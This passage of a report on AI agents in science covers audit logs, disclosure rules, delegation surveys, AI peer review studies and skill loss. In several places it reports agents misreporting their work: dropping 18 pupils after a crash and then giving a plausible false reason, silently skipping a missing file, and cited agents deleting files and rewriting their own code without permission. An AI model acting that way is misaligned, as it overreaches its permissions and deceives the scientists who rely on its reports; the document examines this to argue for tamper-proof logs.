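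A laboratory has already kept this kind of record of agents' work. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), several agents measured, analysed and decided what to do next under high-level guidance from one scientist. The complete logs, including the agents' exchanges with each other, show how the agents and the scientist divided the decisions.

### An agent's explanation of its own work

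The psychologist could ask the agent why it dropped the 18 pupils. It might reply that their absences were random and that excluding them is standard practice. That sounds reasonable, but the record shows that the agent dropped them after its script crashed. Mo warns that an agent's answers may not reflect the process that produced its results. The model generates an explanation when asked, and that explanation can be plausible even if it doesn't describe what happened.

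A log is stronger evidence than an agent's own explanation because separate software can record each action as it happens. A reader can't fully tell from the log why an agent changed a script, but can tell the order of events, and any explanation that contradicts that order is wrong. One agent submitted an isopropyl ester that it had already ruled out, which was clear only from the trace.

People rationalise their decisions too. Mo answers that colleagues can question them, and that people who give unreliable explanations lose credibility over time. Those pressures give people a reason to be careful, though they don't make human explanations accurate.

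An agent's report may also leave out something important. Suppose the psychologist asks for an analysis that accounts for pupils' attendance, but the attendance file is missing. The agent does the analysis without it and doesn't mention the problem. If the psychologist reads only the report, she could assume that the agent used the file. A log of every attempt to open a file would include the failed one.

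The software that runs the agent should write the log and must store it where the agent can't change it. Pennock and colleagues cite studies in which AI agents deleted files and rewrote their own code without permission. If the agent writes the log itself, the log is only another explanation from the agent.

### Symposium and Traceable Trust

*Symposium* (Pratt, 2026) presents a system for research groups whose agents build on each other's work. Agents publish data, analyses and arguments to a shared history that nobody can alter. To correct a mistake, an agent publishes a new entry and explains how it replaces the old one. Anyone who relied on the old entry can still read it.

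Each argument must state its claim, the conditions under which the claim holds, the reasoning and the purpose. It must also link every part of the claim to evidence or declare that part an assumption. A link can be as precise as a single cell in a table of protein measurements, as in one of Pratt's examples. Except for the conclusions of earlier arguments, an agent can cite material as evidence only if whoever published it declared it suitable for that use. A reader can follow the links back and may discover that three apparently separate pieces of evidence all come from the same dataset.

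Traceable Trust deals with the moment before a laboratory acts on an AI system's output. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Traceable Trust for action-ready artificial intelligence in bioscience*, sets out six questions for that decision:

- What evidence supports the output?
- What capability does someone claim for the system?
- How much freedom to act have people given it?
- What threshold must the output meet before it authorises action?
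- Who can override the decision?
- How will the outcome inform later decisions?

Suppose an agent recommends a bacterial strain for producing an enzyme. Symposium would preserve the measurements and assumptions behind the recommendation, but nothing in its design would stop the laboratory from growing the wrong strain. Its users, both people and agents, must judge the arguments themselves. Under Traceable Trust, the laboratory would decide in advance how strong the evidence must be and who can reject a recommendation. A laboratory could combine the two by using a Symposium record to check whether the evidence is strong enough.

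Pratt's design also has agents state the purpose of an argument, so that later readers can see what it was meant to support. An argument written to justify a cheap follow-up experiment may be too weak to support advice to patients. But the software can check only that an agent has written something under "purpose" or "reasoning", not that it is true or sensible. Like any other explanation by an agent, these entries are harder to verify than the links to data and code.

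Symposium allows an agent to be both the publisher and the author of an entry. The entry then identifies the system that made a claim but not the person responsible for it, so a group that agreed with Pennock and colleagues would have to name a responsible human for each agent. A permanent record also causes difficulty when a participant withdraws from a study. Groups that study people should keep personal data out of the permanent record and store it elsewhere, since Symposium can point to external data.

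There is little evidence yet about how well either design works. Pratt provides working software, but agents generated the examples in the paper, and Pratt does not claim that the biology in them is accurate. Lobentanzer illustrates Traceable Trust with three case studies. A useful test would be to plant errors in a set of agent projects and compare how many errors researchers find, and how quickly, with and without each system.

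### Disclosure rules

Ai2's interviewees considered it urgent to develop and enforce guidelines. The rules on authorship are fairly settled, since most publishers and journals prohibit naming AI systems as authors, according to Pennock and colleagues. According to *Agentic AI in Research*, part of a handbook from Harvard's Kempner Institute, authors must also tell journals and preprint servers if they made significant use of generative AI, and they remain responsible for everything in the paper. The preprint server arXiv also holds authors fully responsible for a paper, however they generated its content.

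The Kempner Institute's guidance covers disclosure and data handling. Researchers may send confidential data only to a service whose agreement covers data of that sensitivity. Funders can make such rules a condition of access, as NIH does when it forbids researchers to enter controlled genomic data into public AI tools. The Kempner guidance also recommends more careful review as agents become more capable and autonomous, because people trust fluent output too easily.

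Journals still disagree about which uses of AI authors should disclose, in how much detail and where in the paper. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a workshop where participants wondered what would happen if AI use became so pervasive that it bypassed disclosure and evaluation. AI is already part of search engines, word processors and laboratory equipment. If authors had to report every use, nearly every paper would carry a similar statement, and readers would learn little from it.

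Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, notes that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped, even though AI systems now help decide what to study. Trattner proposes keeping a short record during the work so that others can check those choices. Suppose an agent ranks 200 genes and a laboratory studies the top five. The statement "we used AI to analyse data" would be true, but it wouldn't tell readers that the agent had effectively chosen the subject of the paper. A decision record could give the ranking, the reasons for it and the name of the person who accepted it.

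Such a record would be much shorter than a full log, so reviewers might read it. But it would depend on the researchers' judgement about which choices mattered. The psychologist in the reading trial didn't know that the agent had dropped 18 pupils, so she couldn't have listed that decision. Laboratories therefore need to keep the full log too, even if they publish only the short version. According to Mo, no major journal requires authors to submit logs.

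Compliance is hard to measure because nobody can reliably identify AI-generated text. Pennock and colleagues note that some researchers have used LLMs to review papers, usually in violation of journal or publisher policies, but they don't estimate how many. Reviewers can't be expected to notice undisclosed use either. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) describes four papers written by Carl, an AI system, with varying amounts of human help. Conference reviewers who didn't know about Carl accepted three of them.

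Editors also have more papers to handle. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite cite a study of 6,957 initial submissions to the journal *Organization Science*, where submissions rose 42% after the release of ChatGPT. AI-associated writing accounted for nearly all the increase. The study doesn't show how many authors broke disclosure rules, but the extra submissions leave editors less time to check for violations.

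The present system also discourages authors from disclosing much, because a detailed disclosure invites more questions than a vague one. Journals could weaken the incentive to be vague by asking for the action records behind a random sample of accepted papers. If a journal audited one paper in 20, a laboratory that published ten papers without keeping records would have about a 40% chance of at least one audit. For studies with confidential data, the auditors would have to inspect the records on the university's own servers.

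## Which tasks scientists would hand over

Scientists who must answer for an agent's work have good reason to be selective about what they delegate. Those Ai2 interviewed differed on what they would hand over, and no single rule would have suited all their tasks. Many would gladly delegate tedious work, such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting experimental procedures and administration, which could free them for fieldwork, mentoring or new ideas. An agent might also examine more data than anyone could by hand.

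The scientists' views differed on using AI for research ideas and writing. According to EconoTimes, one biologist would not use AI to come up with research ideas, whereas an anthropologist thought it could write the routine descriptions of a study's methods and findings. These positions are compatible, since the biologist might still let an agent draft a methods section and the anthropologist might also decline to use one for ideas.

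The scientists' preferences would be hard to turn into a rule such as "AI may write but not think". In a chemistry paper, describing a result may mean restating a table in words. In anthropology, the choice of words for what happened at a funeral can be the analysis itself, so letting AI write the description could mean handing over the analysis. The anthropologist was interested in having AI write *routine* descriptions, and only someone who knows the material can tell which ones are routine.

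### Reasons for drawing the line

Four considerations would explain most of these preferences: how serious an error would be, how easily the scientist could spot it, whether the task is where the scientist contributes original ideas, and who is responsible for the outcome.

Two tasks that both involve writing code can differ in how safe they are to delegate. A script that renames 3,000 copied image files is safe to delegate because a mistake is obvious and the originals still exist. An error in a script that calculates drug doses for an animal experiment could kill the animals and ruin the study, so the scientist responsible for them would want to read every line.

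A methods description is easy to check because the scientist did the experiment and will notice if the draft gives the wrong temperature. Handing over large datasets is less comfortable, since an agent is most useful when there is too much data to examine by hand, which is also when its errors are hardest to see.

The biologist's refusal to use AI for research ideas probably had more to do with originality, or with doubts about the quality of the ideas, than with the risk of bad ones, since a bad idea does little harm if the scientist rejects it at once. Bao and colleagues provide some support for the doubts about quality. They found that non-reasoning models tend to propose similar ideas. A scientist may also regard choosing the question as the part of the job that makes the research theirs, and a better model wouldn't change that.

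### Doctoral students' comfort with AI

A much larger sample shows a similar preference for handing over some tasks before others. In *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, Angelini and Lyrvall (2026) analysed how comfortable 3,785 PhD students in 107 countries were with using AI tools for five research activities, based on *Nature*'s graduate survey from May and June 2025. Of these students, 52% were comfortable with using AI to summarise the literature, and 43% with using it to keep track of new papers. The figure was about 30% each for writing an article, analysing data and designing experiments.

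The researchers used latent class analysis to look for groups with similar attitudes. This method assumes that respondents belong to a few hidden groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer, and estimates the group sizes and probabilities that best account for the combinations of answers people gave. Four groups gave the best balance between fitting the data and keeping the groups simple and distinct. The table shows the percentage of each group who were very or somewhat comfortable with each use.

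| Profile | Share of students | Writing an article | Collecting and analysing data | Designing experiments | Tracking literature | Summarising literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | 44% | 33% | 33% | 36% | 48% | 60% |
| Status quo | 34% | 8% | 8% | 7% | 22% | 25% |
| All-purpose | 16% | 77% | 74% | 76% | 84% | 94% |
| Undecided | 7% | 21% | 10% | 10% | 19% | 29% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. On each of the five items, between 57% and 81% of undecided students answered "don't know".

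Angelini and Lyrvall describe the largest group of students as widely accepting AI for literature tasks and resisting it for work closer to the intellectual contribution. "Resisting" seems too strong, because 36% of this group were comfortable with using AI to design experiments, 33% were uncomfortable and most of the rest were neutral. The other groups also preferred literature tasks. Members of the largest group were 24 percentage points more likely to be comfortable with AI for summarising papers than for designing experiments, and the gap was 18 or 19 points in every other group. The groups differ much more in how comfortable students are with AI overall than in which tasks they would hand over first. The survey therefore supports the idea that the task matters, but comfort seems to fall gradually across tasks rather than drop at a clear boundary.

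Doctoral students in their first two years, who had access to capable AI tools from the start, were no more or less likely than other students to belong to any group. STEM students were more likely than those in medicine and health to belong to the status quo group rather than the division of labour group.

The survey measured how comfortable students were with uses of AI, not whether they considered those uses legitimate. A student may be uncomfortable because a use seems dishonest, because the tool makes mistakes, or because they have never tried it. Students who are uncomfortable may also still use AI. Only 16% of the students never used it in their research, so even if all of them were in the status quo group, about half of that group would still use it at least occasionally.

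The students chose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on *Nature*'s website and related sites or receiving an email, so the percentages may not hold for PhD students in general. The survey also excluded the social sciences, so it can't show whether the anthropologist's view is common among anthropologists. The survey's examples of AI tools were ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude. A student who was comfortable in 2025 asking a chatbot to summarise a paper might feel differently about an agent that chooses which papers to read.

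### What scientists ask ChatGPT to do

Records of actual use avoid some of these problems. Liao and colleagues sorted messages from 1,819 scientists by research activity. For the average scientist, 28% of messages were for reading and learning and 27% were for writing and communication, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an account of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

Heavy use of AI for reading fits the students' attitudes well. Heavy use for writing seems to conflict with them, since half the students were uncomfortable with using AI to write a research article, but a message about writing may concern an email or the grammar of one sentence. Message counts are also a poor measure of how much work a scientist has delegated. Twenty short questions about a paper count twenty times as much as one request to write a program that would have taken all afternoon.

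The records differ most from the biologist's position when it comes to ideas. About 68% of the scientists sent ChatGPT at least three messages to explore or refine research ideas. They asked it to propose research questions in about 23% of these messages, to improve an idea they already had in 36%, and to help with a specific question they supplied in 35%. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring a new direction often asked the AI what to investigate, but once they were developing a particular question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked for refinement or criticism.

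Many people would accept using AI to criticise ideas but object to using it to generate them, since a colleague who criticises an idea doesn't become its source. In *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, an article for a Chinese science newspaper, 许 (2026) reports that Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, worries that AI-generated ideas could concentrate research on the same fashionable topics. The ChatGPT messages can't settle whether this happens, because they don't show which ideas the scientists went on to pursue.

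Scientists usually stayed involved after delegating a task, though they often didn't continue the conversation. On average, they asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests. In a separate survey of 251 participants, about 45% said that the time they spent checking and correcting answers limited the tool's value. The same group estimated that coding would take almost three times as long without AI, and developing ideas twice as long. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts such estimates, especially when they come from AI enthusiasts.

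The participants were probably keener on AI than most scientists. They belonged to a programme that gives researchers free access to OpenAI's advanced models. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), the company chose the first large group by lottery from more than 13,000 applications, which left out anyone who didn't want access enough to apply. The study covered seven fields, from biology to physics, but no social science.

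OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that scientists rely on ChatGPT, and it published the study on the day it announced the programme's expansion to 200,000 researchers. Software classified the messages and the research team never read them, which protected the scientists' privacy but meant that nobody could check the classifications by hand. The broad pattern is still plausible. In a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists used it for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts. Neither company's records can show which tasks scientists deliberately keep away from AI, because those tasks produce no messages.

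### Laboratory and field work

Chat records also miss most of what scientists do away from a computer. Hall's *Scientific American* article, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes the Google study as showing heavy use of AI but less help in the laboratory. To find out why, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 hands-on researchers in fields such as nuclear fusion, neuroscience, primate behaviour and biochemistry for *Beyond the Desk*. They held the interviews at the researchers' workplaces where possible, so that the researchers could point to their equipment as they explained their work.

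Some experiments were too delicate for scientists to risk an AI error. Neuroscientists who implant sensors in rodents' brains, for example, can't undo a bad cut. AI was also hard to use in some settings. A physicist in a full-body clean-room suit can't easily type a question, and a biochemist may be hurrying between incubators and centrifuges to keep cells alive.

The participants also doubted that AI could match their tacit knowledge. A model trained on text can't have learned a technique that nobody has described. A fusion scientist may know by touch whether a tiny fuel capsule is sitting correctly in the tool. A roboticist at a remote volcano had to improvise with the materials available to get an experiment working.

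Some of these barriers are easier to remove than others. A hands-free microphone might solve the biochemist's problem next year, but it wouldn't help a neuroscientist who fears a surgical error. Better robots might eventually help with both. Laboratory robots that handle liquids are still expensive and inflexible, so most academic laboratories do this work by hand.

At the end of each interview, participants sketched an ideal AI assistant. Their designs would keep track of unfinished tasks, organise the laboratory's shared knowledge, monitor the scientists' health, scout field sites or do physical chores. They generally preferred a system that stayed in the background and prevented lapses of memory or attention. Ai2's interviewees wanted something similar when they offered to hand over documentation and administration, which suggests that the preference isn't limited to desk work. One participant,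 an experimental psychologist, didn't want AI to take away the chance to "do the actual work [myself]".

The study had 12 participants, recruited by email and through personal contacts, so it can't show how common these views are. Most participants understood "AI" to mean a chatbot such as ChatGPT. People who had worked with a good laboratory robot might have chosen different tasks to hand over.

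### Peer review

Some of the scientists Ai2 interviewed welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but had concerns about confidentiality and fairness in using AI to peer-review someone else's unpublished work, EconoTimes reports.

Authors can agree among themselves to share their draft with an AI company, but a reviewer receives the manuscript in confidence, without their permission to share it. If the manuscript describes a promising new compound, a leak could prevent the authors from patenting it or let a rival publish first. A local model would avoid this problem.

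It would not make the review fair. Authors who ask for comments can ignore the foolish ones, but journals usually expect them to answer every point in a formal review. Li (2026) makes this distinction in *Is AI review better than human review?* and is much less worried about AI as an optional second opinion. Li once saw AI produce more than 30 points on a single paper. At 20 minutes each, answering them would take the authors more than ten hours, even if none mattered.

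Journals differ in their policies on reviewers' use of AI. Bik says that many restrict or prohibit it. Finance and accounting journals disagree about whether to allow it, according to Lu, Luo and Yu's *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026). Angelini and Lyrvall note that major publishers treat using AI to evaluate other people's work separately from using it to do research or prepare a manuscript. These distinctions are sensible, because a single rule for all uses would be either too strict for authors or too loose for reviewers.

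Scientists seem to have adopted AI for peer review faster than the rules have changed. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, 许 reports, though the study classified uses automatically, so the figure may include some people assessing their own drafts. The temptation is understandable. Reviewing is usually unpaid, and much of it falls to early-career researchers, as Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* The artificial intelligence conference AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people.

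AAAI responded by using AI openly. It gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human reviews, and authors didn't have to respond to the AI review. This addresses much of the interviewees' concern about fairness. It may also help with confidentiality, because a conference can choose one system and negotiate terms for it, which thousands of reviewers using their own chatbot accounts can't do.

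### Models as reviewers

Whether an AI review is fair also depends on its quality and on how much the verdict changes with the choice of model. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four LLMs review 200 articles that journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* had already published. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews. One model did so for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them, so those two disagreed about 165 of the 200 articles.

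The totals also show that the spread came mostly from one lenient model. The two extreme models gave 235 of the 605 harsh verdicts, so the other two gave 370 between them, and each must have been harsh on at least 85% of the articles. An author whose reviewer happened to use the lenient model would have had a great advantage.

A call for major revision of a published article may be right, because good journals do publish papers with serious problems. Hamroun's second experiment is more informative. Each manuscript contained one planted methodological or statistical flaw, and the share of flaws detected ranged from 17% for the worst model to 60.5% for the best.

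A small change in the instructions can also change an AI reviewer's verdict. Torres (2026), in issue *No. 034* of a newsletter about AI in science, describes an experiment in which Bastien Le Guellec and Su Hwan Kim had four models review 200 published papers. Adding a sentence saying that the manuscript had already been revised once raised the overall acceptance rate from 4% to 18%. Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate rose from 15.5% to 68.5%, which accounts for nearly the whole increase if all four models reviewed the same number of papers. The papers hadn't changed, although some leniency towards a revised paper is reasonable.

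Other studies found the opposite fault. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that models gave inflated scores, missed errors and described figures that the researchers had not supplied. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones, but Google's was generally more generous than the others. The strictness of AI reviewers varies with the model and the prompt.

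Human reviewers set a low standard in some respects. Torres also describes an audit of 110 published economics and political science articles that found substantive coding errors in 26. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct, even though editors and authors had judged the human reviews to be unusually good.

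Li objects that King and Worthington used ChatGPT to judge many of the reviews, and AI systems may favour text that resembles their own. Former editors also chose between reviews, but they hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would. Comparisons at individual journals have also had mixed results. For 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. But for 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

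The AAAI authors preferred the AI review in more categories than they preferred the human ones. Their main complaints were its weak judgement of the big picture, its focus on small points and its excessive length. They didn't have to reply to it, and might have rated it differently if an editor had made them answer every point.

Their complaint about the big picture fits the results from finance. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o referee papers from two sets of 2024 finance meetings, then tracked which ones reached the top three finance journals. A paper that the model scored one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to reach them, after adjusting for the authors' reputations. Only the model's judgements of correctness and exposition helped predict publication, while those of originality and significance did not. A newer model, GPT-5, showed the same pattern. This result calls for some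 caution because the meetings' organisers had presumably already selected papers for their importance, which would leave smaller differences for the model to find.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the model can do the technical check while people judge a paper's contribution. Many scientists divide their own research in a similar way, but Hamroun's planted flaws are a reason not to hand over the technical check completely. Turner (2026) argues in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that AI comments can help authors improve a paper, but that deciding what to publish still requires an accountable editor with human reviewers they trust.

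A journal that wants to use AI on those terms should choose the model and the instructions itself, because otherwise an author's chances will depend partly on which chatbot a reviewer prefers. It should first test the system on papers from its own field with planted errors. It should also get the authors' permission, label the AI's comments and let authors ignore them unless the editor thinks a point is important enough to need an answer.

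## Learning, expertise and the role of human scientists

Scientists need expertise to judge an agent's work, and they gain much of it by doing similar work themselves. One early-career biologist described limiting their use of AI while learning skills to teach future students. Another researcher questioned whether a correct result was enough if the person responsible for it had learned nothing.

Whether a correct result is enough depends on the purpose of the work. It is enough when a hospital urgently needs to know which bacterium is in a blood sample. But a doctoral project is supposed to produce a scientist as well as a thesis, so it partly fails if the student produces a correct chapter and learns nothing from it.

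According to EconoTimes, Ai2's researchers concluded that the effect on learning depends on the person and the task. Automating a familiar procedure may save an experienced scientist time, while a trainee may benefit from doing it independently. A biologist who has counted cells in hundreds of microscope images will notice if software counts a clump of three cells as one, but a student who has seen only the totals may not know that clumps can be miscounted. Having an agent do the counting would save both of them an afternoon, but the student would lose a chance to learn how to check later images.

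The distinction doesn't depend on seniority. A professor who takes up an unfamiliar statistical method is a trainee again, and may have less time to practise than a student.

### What programmers learned with an AI assistant

The most direct experimental evidence comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn Trio, a Python library new to all of them. They were mostly junior and had used Python at least weekly for a year or more. The researchers randomly assigned some of them an AI assistant. Everyone completed two coding tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

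PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the trial, describes this as scoring 17% lower, but the gap is 17 percentage points, which makes the AI group's average about a quarter lower. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, so on average its members learned less and saved little or no time.

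*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports the gap as 0.738 standard deviations. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a random developer from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time. With two equal groups of 26, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about four to 30 percentage points. The trial is good evidence that the assistant reduced learning, but its estimate of how much is imprecise.

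Developers' scores seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it generate their code scored below 40%. This is encouraging for people who want to learn while using AI, but the participants chose their own approach, so developers who were already better at learning may have been more likely to ask conceptual questions.

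The trial measured the ability to understand, read and debug code, which scientists need to check an agent's analysis. The quiz came immediately after the tasks, so the trial doesn't show whether the gap lasts, and a doctoral student has years to close it. Designing a controlled experiment or interpreting an interview may also depend on different kinds of practice. The result therefore applies best to a student learning to analyse data in code, and much less well to one learning fieldwork.

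*When the Scaffold Stays On* studied learners outside the laboratory and found that cohorts practised differently, in a way consistent with AI use. Neither differences in existing skill nor established users taking up AI explained this, but the study doesn't establish that AI caused it.

### Experienced doctors and unaided work

People can also lose skills they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

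The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was observational, so changes in workload or in which patients were examined could explain some of it. The task also differs from most research. An endoscopist looks for the same kind of growth several times a day, while a scientist may run a particular analysis twice a year and forget much of it in between, even without AI. The study is better evidence about routine visual work, such as classifying cells or galaxies, than about designing experiments.

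Laboratories might store some know-how for agents to use, so that fewer people would need it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes "skills", which are often simple text files with instructions for an agent to carry out a task. A laboratory could write down how its best technician prepares a cell culture and give the instructions to every agent. This would preserve some knowledge that might otherwise be lost when the technician leaves. But somebody has to acquire the knowledge first, and has to notice when the instructions stop working, for example because a supplier has changed an ingredient.

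### Excitement and existential concern

Ai2's interviewees were divided between excitement about faster progress and existential concern about human scientists' role. The excitement is easy to defend, because a cancer patient benefits from an earlier treatment whether a person or an agent discovered it. If scientists reject a faster method to preserve their own role, patients wait longer for treatment. Agents may also enable discoveries that nobody would otherwise have made.

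In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 98% of the scientists who responded thought AI would speed up discovery in their field, although they had all applied for free access to ChatGPT.

The concern is partly that expertise could be lost. If universities and funders reward only results, a laboratory has little reason to let a student spend a month on an analysis that an agent can do in an hour. In 20 years, few people might be able to tell whether the agent had done it properly. Participants at the workshop that *Issues in Science and Technology* covered also wondered whether people might skip the thinking step altogether (Aiken, 2026).

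Automating science could also change who directs it and what the work is like. Mol (2026), in *How to be a scientist in the age of AI*, argues that universities would still have a place if computers automated most discovery, because AI companies have different incentives. These companies compete to produce the best model and impress investors, and solving famous problems helps with both. Answering a question about the ecology of one river may help with neither, even if the people who live beside it badly need the answer. Mol also lists skill atrophy and loss of joy among the threats to science. Joy matters because many people accept years of modest pay and uncertain employment because they enjoy working things out.

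### The case against autonomous science

Hogg's title, *Agentic research is oxymoronic*, makes a claim about the definition of research. If human interpretation is essential to research, then work done without it is not research. Someone could accept that definition and still want the results. If an agent found a safe new antibiotic, doctors would want to test it whether or not the work was called research. Hogg also predicts that LLM agents will lead to distrust in the literature. That prediction is more useful because researchers could test it by asking scientists to judge the same findings with different accounts of how much of the interpretation a person had done.

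Hosseini (2026), in *Does science need autonomous AI?*, a newspaper commentary, goes through the usual arguments for autonomy and rejects each one:

- **Health:** Discoveries improve health only when science serves human values, which people disagree about and can't easily turn into rules for an AI system.
- **Cost:** Claims of savings often leave out development, environmental damage, human oversight and work that has to be redone after an error.
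- **Urgency:** Autonomous tools produce a lot of poor material for people to sort through. For climate change, we already have enough evidence and plans to know what to do.

The cost argument is a good reason to ask for full accounts, but the answer could differ between projects. The climate argument is less convincing, because governments can act on existing evidence while scientists look for longer-lasting batteries, which would make some climate policies cheaper.

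Hosseini also worries that reports of autonomous research will focus on outcomes, because people will know little about the process. The public would then hear less about uncertainties and open questions. He doubts that regulation and built-in guardrails would solve these problems, since AI systems don't always follow instructions and people can remove the guardrails.

His alternative is to put "AI in the loop", with people doing the research and AI systems checking and strengthening it. This would keep scientists in practice, and it suits problems such as finding coding errors in a finished analysis, but it would give up much of the potential gain in speed. A lot of research could fall between the two arrangements. For example, a chemist might choose the question and the safety limits, let an agent run experiments overnight, and decide in the morning what the results mean.

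### How well models choose experiments

The dispute matters more if agents can do more than routine work. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested a more demanding skill, designing experiments and interpreting the results. They wrote eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent ran it on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, and reported the results. The model then decided what to try next. An attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall.

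The researchers also recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task with the same coding agent and limits, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best attempt on each task was the standard for the models.

A model's score, its compute multiplier, compares how much chip time the expert and the model needed to reach the same result:

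compute multiplier = expert's chip time / model's chip time

If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so its advantage could be slight or more than fourfold. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final results, relative to the experts', have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months.

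An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. This answers part of Hosseini's objection about cost. If an expert spent ten hours checking the model's work at the study's rate of $119 an hour, the total would rise to $1,472, still less than a sixth of the expert's cost. The figures don't separately count environmental damage or the cost of developing the model.

An LLM sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a component missing from the existing literature. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either. Most of them combined known methods, as did most of the better model submissions. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence that the experts were more inventive, and its tasks may simply have rewarded good combinations.

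The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A scientist who took over its results would need to know to repeat them, which is the kind of habit people learn by mistaking noise for improvement.

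TasteVal's tasks also had clear scores and quick feedback, which many scientific questions lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never attempted the harder version. None of the tasks tested whether a model could choose a problem worth solving.

### Epoch AI's tests of its own work

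The research group Epoch AI got a less favorable result when it tested models on work its staff do regularly. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, using the standards they apply to people. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. A model can have a high average and fail every task because a report can satisfy most of the requirements and still miss the main finding.

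The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let an agent decide whether its work needs a human editor. Still, the standard was demanding enough that a capable newcomer who didn't know how Epoch works might also have fallen short. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

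The two studies are compatible. In TasteVal, models had a fixed problem and feedback on how well each attempt had done, while Epoch's staff expected them to work out what mattered to a reader. Both studies concern AI or research about AI, so neither shows how an agent would choose experiments in ecology or questions for an interview. They do suggest that "research judgement" is too broad a label, because a model can be better than an expert at choosing the next experiment and worse at recognising which result is most important.

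### Roles that a better model would not fill

Some tasks belong to people only because people currently do them better than AI. Others require someone who can take responsibility, or are valuable because they help a person understand something. The table applies this distinction to several parts of research.

| Role | What it mainly requires | What a better agent would change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next experiment | Ability | It could take over where tests show that it does better |
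| Deciding whether a difference is noise | Ability | It could take over if it reliably repeated experiments |
| Choosing a problem worth years of work | Ability and values | It could predict success, but people would still decide what they want to know |
| Accepting a risk to participants | Responsibility | It could give better advice to those who decide |
| Answering for a published paper | Responsibility | There might be fewer errors to answer for |
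| Understanding why a result is true | Understanding | It could explain more clearly, but a person would still have to learn |

Whether an agent should be called a scientist depends on which of these roles the word covers. Undark includes Robin and Kosmos in a growing group of so-called "AI scientists", but Pennock and colleagues reject the term. Their position will seem reasonable to anyone who thinks of a scientist as the person responsible for the results, though after TasteVal it may seem stubborn to those who think a scientist's main role is choosing experiments.

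A scientist who can't recognise a faulty analysis is accountable for it only in name, so skill loss is a problem even if scientists keep all their formal roles.

Trainees might be able to skip some skills if an agent's errors on a task were rare and well understood. Scientists already rely on instruments they couldn't build and statistical software they have never inspected, and they can do so responsibly because other people have measured how often these tools fail and under what conditions. For new analyses, where an agent may take a different route each time, somebody still has to be able to follow the work.

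### Training with AutoDiscovery

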